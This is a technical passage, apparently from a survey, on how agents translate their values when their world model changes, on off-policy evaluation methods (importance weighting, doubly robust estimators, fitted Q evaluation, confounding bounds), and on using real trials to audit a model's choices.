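De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the mapping that de Blanc's program found, with very small probabilities left out. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

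| Square in the new model | Counts as old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, which is what most people would expect.

### Where the translation is arbitrary

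The other goal is harder to translate. In the four-square corridor, the third square was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the five-square corridor, these descriptions fit different squares. The mapping gives full utility to the square one step from the right end and half to the square two steps from the left. If the designer had chosen the third square for its distance from the left end, these two utilities are the wrong way round, but the old utility function does not record the designer's reason.

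A similar gap appears when the new model is more detailed. Suppose an agent wants to be high on a hill, which its old model divides into five levels worth 1 to 5. The new model divides each of these into four. If each small level keeps the value of the large level that contains it, the top four are all worth 5. But utility could also rise by 0.25 with each small level, making the top four worth 4.625, 4.875, 5.125 and 5.375. Their average is still 5, so both versions fit the old utility function. If climbing from the lowest of the four to the summit itself lowers utility by 0.5, the climb is worthwhile only in the second version, where being at the summit adds 0.75. De Blanc's method might blend neighbouring levels, as it did with the middle square of the corridor, but it would do so to match the models' predictions, which don't show how smoothly the agent's utility was supposed to rise.

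The method also gives an answer when the thing the agent valued is missing from the new model. In the incense burner's old model, the ghost is either happy, worth 1, or unhappy, worth 0. Burning incense makes it happy, waiting leaves it as it was, and he senses no difference either way. His new model has one state and no ghost. Let p be the probability with which this state counts as "happy ghost". The old model can reproduce the new one perfectly with any p, so p depends only on how well the new model can reproduce the old one. The old model makes four predictions, one for each action from each starting mood, and three of them end with a happy ghost. The best match is therefore p = ¾, which makes the world without ghosts worth 0.75. If he had known of two brands of incense with the same effect, five of six predictions would have ended with a happy ghost, and the same world would be worth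 0.83.

These numbers do not affect his choices, because the new model gives the same utility whatever he does, so he has no reason left to burn incense. That may be the right conclusion, but the method gives no sign that the translation has failed, and it leaves out anything else the incense may have meant to him.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the program found several local optima, which are pairs of mappings that no small change improves, and the published mapping is the best of ten runs. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths.

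An arbitrary translation, like a value error, does harm only if it changes a decision. The summit ranks at least as high as anywhere else in both versions of the hill, so an agent that loses nothing by climbing can go there without deciding which version is right.

### Letting the agent decide

Some researchers who discussed Wentworth's problem argued that no outside rule should decide how an agent's values are translated into a new model, because the agent has its own preferences about what to do when the new model lacks a concept those values relied on. People have often found that something they valued was not what they thought, and have revised their goals in ways they accept.

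How much the incense burner has to revise his values depends on how many of them rest on his belief in ghosts. If he also loves his family and values honesty for their own sake, he loses little. But suppose he has always thought he should be honest because dishonesty would make his ancestors unhappy. If he learned that there are no ghosts, he might give up honesty, keep it without a reason, or find a new reason for it. Even if he could predict his reaction, he might not trust it. A helper that treated his first reaction as his true preference would then be making a mistake by his own standards. He might want time to think, or advice, before anyone acted on it.

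In other cases, the valued thing still exists but has a different structure than the person thought. For example, many psychologists think of depression as a group of symptoms that reinforce one another instead of a single underlying condition. Someone who wants to end depression still cares about ending it after she hears this. A helper whose model contains only the separate symptoms should not convince her that depression has been cured, and it would help her less effectively if it went back to her simpler model.

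One proposal is that a helper should use whichever model the person being helped believes tracks the things she cares about. People already do this when they trust a psychiatrist's diagnosis more than their own. That trust should depend on whether they have good reason to think the psychiatrist's judgements are accurate. Agreement with their own judgements is a poor test, because a helper could also produce it by deceiving them.

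This proposal gives weight to a person's beliefs as well as her values. Suppose a helper has learned her utility function perfectly but believes that the moon is made of cheese. Its plans for the moon will be bad from her point of view. The helper could instead start from her beliefs and revise them as she would if she saw its evidence. If the evidence would convince her, it would convince this helper too, so the helper loses nothing by starting from her beliefs.

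The argument works best for an ideal reasoner. Real people start with prejudices and make mistakes with evidence, and a helper that copied these would plan badly. Supporters therefore want the helper to use the beliefs and methods that people would endorse on reflection. This makes the proposal more attractive but harder to carry out, because somebody has to work out what people would endorse.

A more mathematical reply treats a person as a learner with a loose framework, instead of assuming that she has one fixed model. The framework includes what she values and leaves most other facts open. Each detailed hypothesis she might come to believe includes an interpretation, which matches the hypothesis's states to the framework's states. For example, a doctor's framework might contain only patients who are well or ill. A theory of humours and a theory of germs would each specify which bodily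 conditions count as illness, so the doctor could change from one theory to the other without losing her goal.

The utility of a state in any hypothesis is the utility of the framework state it matches, so the formula is the same as de Blanc's. But here each hypothesis comes with its interpretation, so the agent doesn't have to search for one after changing its mind. A helper could use the person's framework and starting beliefs and still do better than she does, because it has more information or computing power.

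The limitation is that the framework never changes. If the incense burner's framework has a ghost that is either happy or unhappy, every hypothesis he can consider includes a ghost in one of those moods. For his values to still apply after he discovers that there are no ghosts, the framework must allow for that possibility from the start. He would then have to decide what utility to give a world without ghosts, which is the original problem, except that he would face it before the discovery.

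### Desires that rest on false beliefs

Philosophers asked a related question long before these proposals: is it good for someone to get what she wants if she wants it only because of a false belief? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* divides theories of what is good for a person into three standard families: hedonist, desire and objective list theories. The question is most pressing for desire theories, which hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.

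The easiest cases involve means to an end. A woman wants to drink a tonic because she thinks it will restore her health, but it is poisonous. Her desire for health is sound, and her mistake is an ordinary error about the tonic's value. A desire theory can explain why the tonic is bad for her, since it would damage her health, which she wants for its own sake.

Some theorists go further and count the desires she would have if she knew more. In a dissertation on such "defective desires", Mariqueo Russell describes this as one of two main responses. The other is to count only some of a person's actual desires.

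Theories that appeal to informed desires differ over how much the person should know. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, compares several of them. In 1979, Richard Brandt required only that the person know the established facts. In 1986, Peter Railton required the person to be "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and to make no errors in reasoning. On his view, a person's good is what this informed self would want his actual self to want, not what the informed self would want for himself.

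If a traveller lost in a strange city knew everything about his situation, he would know the way to his hotel and would not want a map. Yet a map still seems good for him, and his informed self, considering what it is like to be lost, would want him to want one.

An informed self who knows only what the traveller could take in is likely to give advice that motivates the traveller, but he may omit a fact that matters. Giving him full information removes that risk, but it may make him so unlike the traveller that it is unclear why his wishes should determine the traveller's good. A helper faces the same trade-off when it decides how far to extend a person's beliefs before consulting her values.

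Murphy defends the simpler theory that a person's good depends on her actual desires. He rejects two common reasons for requiring those desires to be informed. One is that desires based on false beliefs are irrelevant to her well-being, and the other is that desires she lacks only because she lacks true beliefs are relevant to it.

Chappell (2010), in *Desires based on false beliefs*, argues that false beliefs give no reason to move to informed desires, whichever way the desire depends on the belief. Suppose a man wants to harm Joe because he thinks Joe robbed him, and would stop wanting to if he learned that Joe was innocent. He may want to harm Joe only on the condition that Joe is guilty. In that case, harming an innocent Joe does not give him what he wants, so the simple theory already explains why it would not benefit him.

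Alternatively, he may want to harm Joe unconditionally, and learning the truth would merely cause the desire to go away. Chappell compares this to a brain implant that would make him want to eat grass if he learned certain facts about plants. His present tastes depend on his not knowing those facts, but this is no reason for him to eat grass now. Similarly, the fact that new information would remove a desire does not show that anything is wrong with it.

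A supporter of informed desires could object that Joe's innocence is relevant to the wish to harm him, while facts about plants are not relevant to the taste for grass. Chappell's distinction suggests the reply that if innocence matters to the man in this way, his desire was conditional after all. But if the desire really is unconditional, the simple theory implies that harming Joe is good for the man in at least one respect, even though he would be horrified to learn the truth. People who find this unacceptable can restrict which desires count or give up desire theories.

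The implant also shows what can go wrong when a helper corrects somebody's beliefs and then asks what she wants. New information can help her see what would satisfy the desire she already had, or it can give her a different desire, and her answer may be the same in both cases. Suppose the incense burner learns that there are no ghosts and decides to spend the money on visits to his grandmother's surviving sister. He may always have wanted to do right by his grandmother's family, and burned incense because he was mistaken about how to do it. Or he may have wanted only to please his grandmother, and now have a new desire.

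It would help to have asked him beforehand what he would want us to do if there were no ghost. If he had replied that the money should go to her family, the visits would carry out a wish he already had. If he had said that the incense would be pointless, the wish to visit her sister would be new. If he had never considered the question, perhaps neither description is true of him, because his old desire may not have covered a world without ghosts.

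## Estimating value without new trials

A hospital may know exactly what it wants for its patients but have no safe way to try a new treatment policy. It then has to judge the policy from records of patients its doctors treated differently. Estimating a policy's value from records made under a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it where running the policy would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

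Suppose the hospital has 100 records in which doctors chose at random between treatments A and B, giving B with a probability of 0.1. Ten patients received B, and six of them recovered. If a recovery counts as a reward of 1, what is the value of a policy that always gives B?

### Importance weighting

One method gives each record a weight according to how much more often the new policy would have taken the recorded action:

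ρ = π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)

Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the one that produced the records. The estimate is the average of ρ × r over all the records, where r is the reward. Each patient who received B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each patient who received A has a weight of zero. The estimate is therefore 6 × 10/100 = 0.6.

The estimate is right on average if three conditions hold. The doctors must have had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take, the hospital must know those chances, and the records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the recovery.

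Even then, a single estimate can be far from the truth. Each record adds 10 to the total with a probability of about 0.06 and otherwise adds 0, so the standard error is about 0.24. The normal approximation gives a 95 percent interval of 0.13 to 1.07. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Li mention as a stricter guarantee, gives a margin of 1.36 on either side, so its interval excludes no possible value.

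The estimated recovery rate can even exceed 1. If the doctors had happened to give B to 14 patients and 11 had recovered, it would be 1.1. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the total weight, 140, instead of the number of records, which gives 0.79. It has a small bias that disappears as records accumulate, but its estimates vary less.

### A fitted model and its correction

The hospital could instead fit a model to data and calculate the policy's value from the model:

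V̂(s) = Σ π(a|s) · R̂(s, a)

where R̂(s, a) is the predicted reward. Suppose a model fitted to another hospital's records predicts that 80 percent of patients recover with B. The estimate is then 0.8.

Fitted models usually give steadier estimates than importance weighting, because they can pool information about similar patients. Jiang and Li note that fitted models work very well when they have an exact description of each state and every action appears often in every state. Otherwise the model has to generalise. If no model in the chosen family describes the patients accurately, the estimate will be biased, and the size of that bias is hard to work out from the records.

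The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's estimate and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V̂(s) + ρ · [r − R̂(s, a)]

The six patients who recovered with B did 0.2 better than the model predicted, and the other four did 0.8 worse. Their errors add up to 6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −2. Multiplying this sum by the weight of 10 and dividing by the 100 records gives a correction of −0.2, which lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.6.

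Importance weighting also gave 0.6, but with a standard error of 0.24, compared with about 0.17 for the doubly robust estimate, even though the model was wrong about these patients. The model accounts for part of each outcome, so the large weights multiply smaller numbers. A bad enough model increases the standard error. If B really cured only 10 percent of patients, a model that predicted 80 percent would raise it from 0.10 to 0.23.

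The name refers to cases in which the hospital must also estimate the doctors' probabilities. Given enough data, the estimator is then accurate if either of its two parts is right. Suppose the true recovery rate is 0.6 and the hospital wrongly thinks that doctors gave B with a probability of 0.2. This error halves the weights.

| Weight on each B record | Importance weighting | Doubly robust, model predicts 0.8 | Doubly robust, model predicts 0.6 |
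|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The correction can move an estimate further from the truth. If B cured 80 percent of patients, there would be a 12 percent chance of six or fewer recoveries in ten. In that case, the model's 0.8 would be right and the correction would introduce an error.

Jiang and Li also require that neither the model nor the new policy depends on the records used for the correction. A model that had memorised the ten outcomes would make no errors on them, so the correction would be zero even if the model predicted other patients badly. If the hospital chose the policy because it did well on these records, the optimizer's curse would inflate the estimate.

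### Several choices in a row

If a policy makes a series of choices, the weights for each step multiply together. Suppose the doctors choose between A and B five times for each patient, giving B with a probability of 0.1 each time, and the only reward is for recovery at the end. A patient who receives B all five times has a weight of 10⁵, or 100,000. A set of 100 records has about one chance in 1,000 of containing such a patient, so the estimate is nearly always zero. If one appears and recovers, the estimate is 1,000.

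The problem is less severe when the two policies are similar, but it still grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the new policy takes each recorded action with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the weight is 1.2 per step, which multiplies to about 2.5 after five steps and 9,100 after fifty. A step-wise version of the method weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point. This helps with early rewards, but not with a recovery at the end.

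Jiang and Li extend the doubly robust estimator to such sequences by working backwards from the last step:

V_DR(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · [r_t + γ V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

where Q̂ is the model's action value. At each step, the formula compares the model's prediction with what followed and corrects the model's value by the weighted difference.

The estimate is still right on average over many possible sets of records. But only about ten of the hospital's 100 patients received B at the first step, and about one received it at both of the first two. In nine sets of records out of ten, no patient received B at all of the first three steps. The records in those sets correct the model's predictions for only the first two steps and leave the last three unchecked.

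Even with a perfect model, the estimate can vary widely, because the formula removes only the variation that comes from the choice of actions. If recovery also depends on chance, large weights amplify that variation too. Jiang and Li prove that, in some settings, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than theirs. An evaluator who wants a steadier estimate has to assume more about the world, for instance that the model's transition probabilities are accurate. This adds a bias that grows with the error in those probabilities.

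### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying weights by estimating action values one step at a time. (Q is the usual symbol for an action value.) The program starts with any set of values, such as zero for every action in every state, and then repeats these steps:

1. For each recorded step, add the reward to the discounted value of the action that the new policy would take next, using the current values.
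2. Fit new values Q to these targets, by minimising the average of [Q(s, a) − (r + γ Q̄(s′, a′))]², where Q̄ is the previous set of values.
3. Replace the previous values with the new ones.

Each round extends the estimate by one step into the future. For a machine that earns 1 a day and never breaks down, with γ at 0.99, the estimates start at 1, 1.99 and 2.97 and rise towards the true value of 100. If the program could make these updates exactly for every state and action, each round would reduce the largest error by at least 1 percent, and about 460 rounds would reduce it to a hundredth of its original size.

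The hospital's 100 records contain about ten uses of B at each of the five stages. Fitted Q evaluation can combine them, even if no patient received B at all five stages. According to Jiang, importance weighting needs records that cover whole sequences of actions, while some methods, including models fitted by maximum likelihood, only need records that cover the individual states and actions.

This advantage depends on how the state is described. If a patient's chances at the fifth stage depend on how many times she has already received B, the state has to include that number. Only one patient in 10,000 reaches the fifth stage having received B four times, so relevant records are again scarce.

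When the records lack the next state and action, the program has to estimate their value from similar cases, and the next round uses that estimate in its target. Errors can therefore compound. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary work the method often diverged on policies from one common training algorithm. The method can also be sensitive to settings such as network size and learning rate.

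### Options never tried and hidden causes

If the doctors had never given B, its weight would be 1/0 and no formula could recover its value from the records. A fitted model would still give a number, but that number would come entirely from the model's assumptions.

Without such assumptions, the evaluator can only give a range. Suppose a new policy gives 20 percent of patients a third treatment, which nobody has tried, and gives the rest B. If B cures 60 percent of any group, the policy's value is between 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, if the untried treatment never works, and 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68, if it always does.

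A similar problem, called hidden confounding, arises when something missing from the records influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose B cures 60 percent of strong patients and 20 percent of frail ones, and the doctors gave it only to patients who looked strong but didn't record who looked strong. The records still show six recoveries out of ten. But if half of all patients are frail, giving B to everyone would cure only 40 percent.

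In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) think some hidden confounding is almost always present when the evaluator does not know how people made their choices. Clinicians, for example, act on what they see and on conversations that never reach the medical record. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. Patients treated late may do worse partly because they were sicker to begin with.

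In 1990, the economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate the range of values that the data alone allow for a treatment. Of the hospital's 100 patients, six recovered with B, four did not, and nobody knows what B would have done for the other 90, so B's value for the whole group could be anything from 0.06 to 0.96. When there are only two treatments, their ranges always overlap, so the evaluator can never tell from the ranges which treatment is better.

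To narrow the range, the evaluator has to limit how strongly the hidden factor u could have influenced the choice. A common way is to assume that knowing u would multiply or divide the odds of the choice by at most Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [π₀(a|s,u) / (1 − π₀(a|s,u))] ÷ [π₀(a|s) / (1 − π₀(a|s))] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 2, the true probability that a patient would receive B was between 0.05 and 0.18, instead of exactly 0.1. Each B record therefore has a weight between 5.5 and 19, and the weights must still add up to 100. The value is lowest if the six patients who recovered have weights of 5.5, which gives 6 × 5.5/100 = 0.33. It is highest if the four who did not recover have weights of 5.5, which leaves a total weight of 78 for those who did and gives 78/100 = 0.78.

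| Γ | Possible probability of receiving B | Lowest value of B | Highest value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.04 to 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

These ranges leave out sampling error. A million records with the same proportions would remove nearly all of it, but the ranges would be just as wide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise distinguishes between claiming that data support a precise estimate under a model and claiming that the model is strong enough to recover a policy's true effect.

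The table can still help with a decision. Suppose 45 of the 90 patients who received A recovered, so that 51 of the 100 patients recovered in all. The hospital can estimate the value of current practice as 0.51 without correcting for hidden causes, because current practice produced the records. If Γ is at most 1.25, always giving B is at least as good as current practice. The records do not show whether Γ is that low, but a doctor who knows how treatments were chosen may have a view.

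These ranges widen quickly over several decisions. With Γ at 2, the weight for five uses of B could be anywhere from about 5,000 (5.5⁵) to 2.5 million (19⁵). Namkoong and colleagues therefore consider cases in which a hidden factor affects only one decision. For example, an experienced doctor might choose the first treatment partly on instinct, and the team might then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. In their simulations of sepsis and autism treatment, this assumption gave ranges narrow enough to be useful.

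Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow a hidden factor to influence every decision in an endless series, but assume that past actions do not change that factor. This might be true of a patient's income, but not of unrecorded damage from an earlier treatment. Under their assumptions, the range of possible values is as narrow as the evidence allows, because any value in it could be the true one given the data. They warn that without the restriction on the hidden factor, the evaluator might have to be "infinitely conservative".

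### Checking values against the Bellman equation

An evaluator who already has a set of estimated values can check whether they are consistent with one another. The Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

residual(s, a) = Q(s, a) − expected value of [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the policy takes next. If the expected value comes from the agent's own model, the check reveals only mistakes in calculation. The earlier model that left out a machine's breakdowns passes this test, because 1 + 0.99 × 100 is 100, although the machine was really worth about half that.

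The check is more informative if the rewards and next states come from real records. The residual is then the model residual from the exact formula for value error, so if it is zero in every state the policy can reach, the values in those states are all correct. But *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why the value error can be large even when the residual is small.

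First, errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. If γ is 0.99 and every value is 100 too high, the left side is 100 too high and the right side is 99 too high, so the residual is only 1. If each value is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, the residual also averages about 1 in size. An average residual of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere between 0.5 and 100.

The second reason is that records are incomplete. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every value should be zero, and the records contain only a move from one state to another. If γ is 0.99, values of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second give a residual of zero on that record, as does any other pair in the same ratio. Similarly, if the machine does not break down during the recorded period, the mistaken value of 100 has a residual of exactly zero.

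Fujimoto and colleagues used five simulated robots to test how much this matters. They compared fitted Q evaluation with residual minimisation, which adjusts the values to make the recorded residuals as small as possible. The table shows results for records from a version of the policy that took a random action one time in ten. Value errors are percentages of the average true value.

| Robot | Squared residual, residual minimisation | Value error, residual minimisation | Squared residual, fitted Q evaluation | Value error, fitted Q evaluation |
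|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 36% | 1,376 | 13% |
| Hopper | 3.5 | 47% | 18 | 3% |
| Walker2d | 2.1 | 37% | 89 | 4% |
| Ant | 5.4 | 81% | 838 | 11% |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 69% | 138 | 3% |

Fitted Q evaluation had much larger residuals than residual minimisation but much smaller value errors on every robot. Residual minimisation can change both sides of the equation at once, so it can make them agree even when both are wrong. Fitted Q evaluation holds the right side fixed during each round. However, on Hopper, its value error rose from 1 percent with records from the policy itself to 40 percent with one of the noisier sets.

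Fujimoto and colleagues found that smaller residuals went with smaller value errors when the records came from the policy itself and the values being compared were all trained by the same method. The residual is much less reliable for comparing different methods, or when the records come from another policy.

### Agreement among models

Another common check is to train several models and compare their estimates. The largest error must be at least half the gap between any two estimates. If two models value a policy at 0.5 and 0.9, for example, at least one of them is wrong by 0.2 or more. Some planners lower their estimated value for plans on which their models disagree.

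Agreement sets no upper limit. Suppose five models estimate the recovery rate with B at 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and the true rate is 0.6. The estimates differ by at most 0.04, but all of them are wrong by about 0.2. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part b and an independent part with standard deviation σ, the average of n models has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

The spread among the models gives an estimate of σ but contains no information about b. Adding models shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

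Models trained on the same records are likely to share errors. If the records contain no breakdowns, every model may predict that the machine never breaks down. If nobody recorded which patients looked strong, no model can account for that difference. Models from the same family also share its limitations, even if each is trained on a different part of the data. Training the models from different random starting points does not remove any of these errors.

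Agreement between models is better evidence when they could easily have disagreed. If the data came from hospitals where doctors choose treatments for different reasons, the same hidden cause would be less likely to affect all of it, and models with different assumptions would be less likely to share a bias. Importance weighting and a fitted model also make different assumptions, but in the hospital example importance weighting is too imprecise to test the model well. Its estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.24, so it is compatible with the model's 0.8.

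### Choosing among evaluation methods

Off-policy evaluation can help a designer choose among policies, but most evaluation methods have settings that someone must also choose. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and study how to choose among several sets of estimated values when the true value is unknown.

Choosing the values with the lowest average squared one-step error in the records can, like MuZero's training loss, favour the wrong answer when outcomes involve chance. Suppose a raffle ticket is equally likely to win 100 or nothing, and the holder learns the result one step before the prize is paid. Without discounting, the correct values are 50 for the ticket before the draw, 100 for a winning ticket and 0 for a losing one. The value changes by 50 at the draw, so the squared error is 2,500 there and zero at the payment, an average of 1,250. If the winning ticket is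 wrongly valued at 75 and the losing one at 25, the error is 25 at both steps and the average squared error falls to 625.

The squared error counts the luck of the draw as a mistake. To remove that luck, an evaluator would need two independent next steps from the same state and action, which records rarely provide. Liu and colleagues' method, LSTD-Tournament, instead averages the errors before removing their signs, so that good and bad luck cancel. It gives each candidate Q_i the score

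max over k of | average of Q_k(s, a) · [Q_i(s, a) − r − γ Q_i(s′, a′)] |

and chooses the candidate with the lowest score. Multiplying by each candidate's values Q_k in turn makes it harder for errors in different states to cancel. In the raffle, the correct values score zero and the wrong ones score 625. The method's guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right and that the records cover the relevant states and actions well enough.

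The experiments compared LSTD-Tournament with other selection methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using one set of 15 simulators with different gravity and another set with different amounts of noise. Each test treated one simulator as the real world, recorded 3,200 steps in it, and used each method to choose the simulator in the set that would best predict the value of other policies. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable. Some methods did better in particular cases but failed badly when the "real" simulator changed. For example, choosing the simulator with the smallest prediction error worked poorly when the "real" one was very noisy.

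Selecting a simulator was hardest when the candidates differed moderately. Very similar simulators gave nearly the same value, so a wrong choice did little harm, and very different ones were easy to tell apart. When Liu and colleagues removed the true simulator from the candidates, every method's error grew as the remaining simulators became less like it.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026, preprint) multiplies the errors by the differences between candidates instead of by their values. Its guarantees compare the chosen candidate with the best one available, so no candidate has to be exactly right. On the main Hopper tests, the average error in a policy's estimated value was 1.78 with this method, 2.46 and 3.09 with two versions of LSTD-Tournament, and 6.75 with squared one-step errors.

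The results were much worse on DeepOPE, a benchmark with four simulated robots. Van der Laan and colleagues used 220 combinations of robot, records and policy, each with 60 candidates from fitted Q evaluation. With either kind of tournament, the average error was about 0.6 of the distance between the best and worst policies' values. Someone who knew those two values and always guessed the midpoint could never be wrong by more than half that distance. Some of the error may come from the candidates, since no selection method can do better than the best of them.

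Van der Laan and colleagues also tried weighting the records to match the states and actions that the new policy would produce. On the main Hopper tests, this raised the average error from 1.78 to 2.31. But when they made new sets of records in which about one run in ten followed the new policy, a weighted version had a lower average error than the unweighted method and both versions of LSTD-Tournament at every sample size they tested.

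## Checking a model with a few real trials

When records leave a value uncertain, an evaluator may be able to run a few new trials. For example, a hospital could give treatment B to 50 more patients, or an engineer could run a robot's policy 50 times. How much the evaluator learns depends on which cases the trials cover and how the evaluator combines the results with the model's predictions.

### What passing a test shows

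Suppose a model is wrong only about one critical event, which occurs in a share r of test runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that N of them all miss the event is

(1 − r)^N

If r is 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that the event never occurs in 100 runs, and the model then passes with a perfect score. The evaluator needs 299 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, after N runs without a failure, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

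An event that is rare in testing can be common in use, because a planner may head straight for it. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a simulated cart that starts near the middle of a track. The cart can earn up to 0.3 per step far to the left and up to 1 per step far to the right, but a wall blocks the way to the right. The model is exact except that it omits the wall. The acceptance test compares the model with the simulated cart on 40 runs of random actions.

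| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Reward with the true model | Reward with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 17.77 | 0.94 |

A planner with the true model goes left. With the faulty model, the same planner drives right, hits the wall and keeps pushing until the episode ends, because the model still predicts open track ahead. This happened in every episode at every wall position.

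The loss is nearly total wherever the wall is, but the test usually catches a near wall and misses a distant one. The expected loss from trusting a model that passes is the loss multiplied by the chance of a miss. It is about 0.05 with the wall at 4, 11 with the wall at 8 and 15 with the wall at 10. In 300 repetitions of the test with the wall at 8, the faulty model passed 66.7 percent of the time, close to the 66.2 percent that the formula predicted from a separate estimate of r.

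The faulty model often passed the test, even though planning with it was ruinous. Requiring a closer match between predictions and reality does not help, because the faulty model is exactly right until the cart reaches the wall. A model with twice the true drag failed every test, although the planner did just as well with it as with the true model.

Aguilar Martín also had two versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 write the simulation program, using 40 recorded runs and a description that left out the wall. Ten of the 20 sets of runs contained no collision. Every program written from those ten passed the test and sent the planner into the wall. From the other ten, both versions located the wall and added it. But when the hazard was a region of a plane instead of a wall, none of 156 attempts recovered it, even though the recorded runs included contacts with it.

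These tests reused the runs that the language models had used to write the programs, so they could not reveal anything new. If 40 fresh runs were added, the chance that every run misses a wall at 8 would fall from 63 to 40 percent.

The greater weakness is that the test runs are random, unlike the planner's actions. Aguilar Martín calculated the region where the test could rule out a large error in a reasonably smooth model. Only 1.9 percent of the situations for which the misled planner queried its model were in that region. A single real run of the planner's plan would have revealed the wall, since the plan hit it every time.

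One such collision can also be enough to correct the planning. Aguilar Martín tried a planner that marks where a prediction failed and rejects plans that cross that place. This worked after one collision on the cart and a similar pendulum, but with a round obstacle in two dimensions it failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the hardest setting. The loss also depends on the planner. A different search method rarely simulated going past the wall and lost almost nothing, but a search that misses rewards that exist only in the model can also miss real ones.

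### Testing the options the model selects

Ma and Zhao propose a general rule for agents that use a model to screen options. The agent may use the model's predictions freely to decide what to try next, but it should certify an option only from real trials. To certify an option is to declare it the best, or close to the best, with a stated chance of error. They prove that under this rule a bad model can waste trials but cannot raise the chance of a false certificate above the stated level, even if an adversary designed the model.

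Without the rule, an agent can end up using the model's predictions to confirm the model. Suppose two options are worth 0 and 10, and the model swaps their values. If the agent records each prediction as a measurement, every repetition gives the same two numbers and the apparent uncertainty shrinks. The agent soon certifies the worthless option without running any real trials, and this outcome is certain. The same thing can happen when a program stores simulated runs of a policy among the real ones and treats them alike.

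In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why repeating a prediction does not help. An agent computes a prediction from information it already has, so the prediction cannot improve on the best decision that information allows. Only a real run adds evidence. They study three agents that write machine-learning programs, which can take hours to run. When they replaced most runs with a selector that picked the better of two programs 56 percent of the time, all three agents' final scores fell. A selector trained on the real results of 5,000 pairs of programs was right 79.4 percent of the time. It made the agents at least four times faster, and their average scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of the originals.

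An agent that will rely on a model's choices needs to know how often those choices are bad. Testing random options is a poor way to find out, because the agent tends to choose the overrated ones. If the model seriously overrates a share p of all options, the chance that its top choice among N options is one of them can be as high as

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 percent and N is 100, this is 63 percent. To guarantee that at most 1 percent of top choices fail, the agent would have to show that p is below about 1 in 10,000, which takes roughly 30,000 random trials.

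Ma and Zhao's audit uses the model the way the agent will. In each round the agent draws 100 options, finds the one the model rates highest, and tests only that one. About 300 rounds without a failure give the same guarantee as the 30,000 random trials.

In one case from materials science, an automated laboratory guided by a model's rankings reported dozens of new compounds. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known. Checking the model's top choices revealed this problem, which a check of its average accuracy would have missed.

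An audit of this kind shows that the chosen option is about as good as predicted, but the model may still have underrated a better one. To check, the agent can draw one extra option in each round and test whether it beats the chosen option by more than some tolerance. If the agent chooses among 100 options and accepts a 10 percent risk of missing a clearly better one, the chance that any single option is clearly better has to be below about 0.1 percent. Showing this takes about 3,000 rounds of two trials each. In one of Ma and Zhao's simulated problems, the check for better options needed at least 5,990 trials, while about 250 were enough to check that the chosen options were about as good as predicted.

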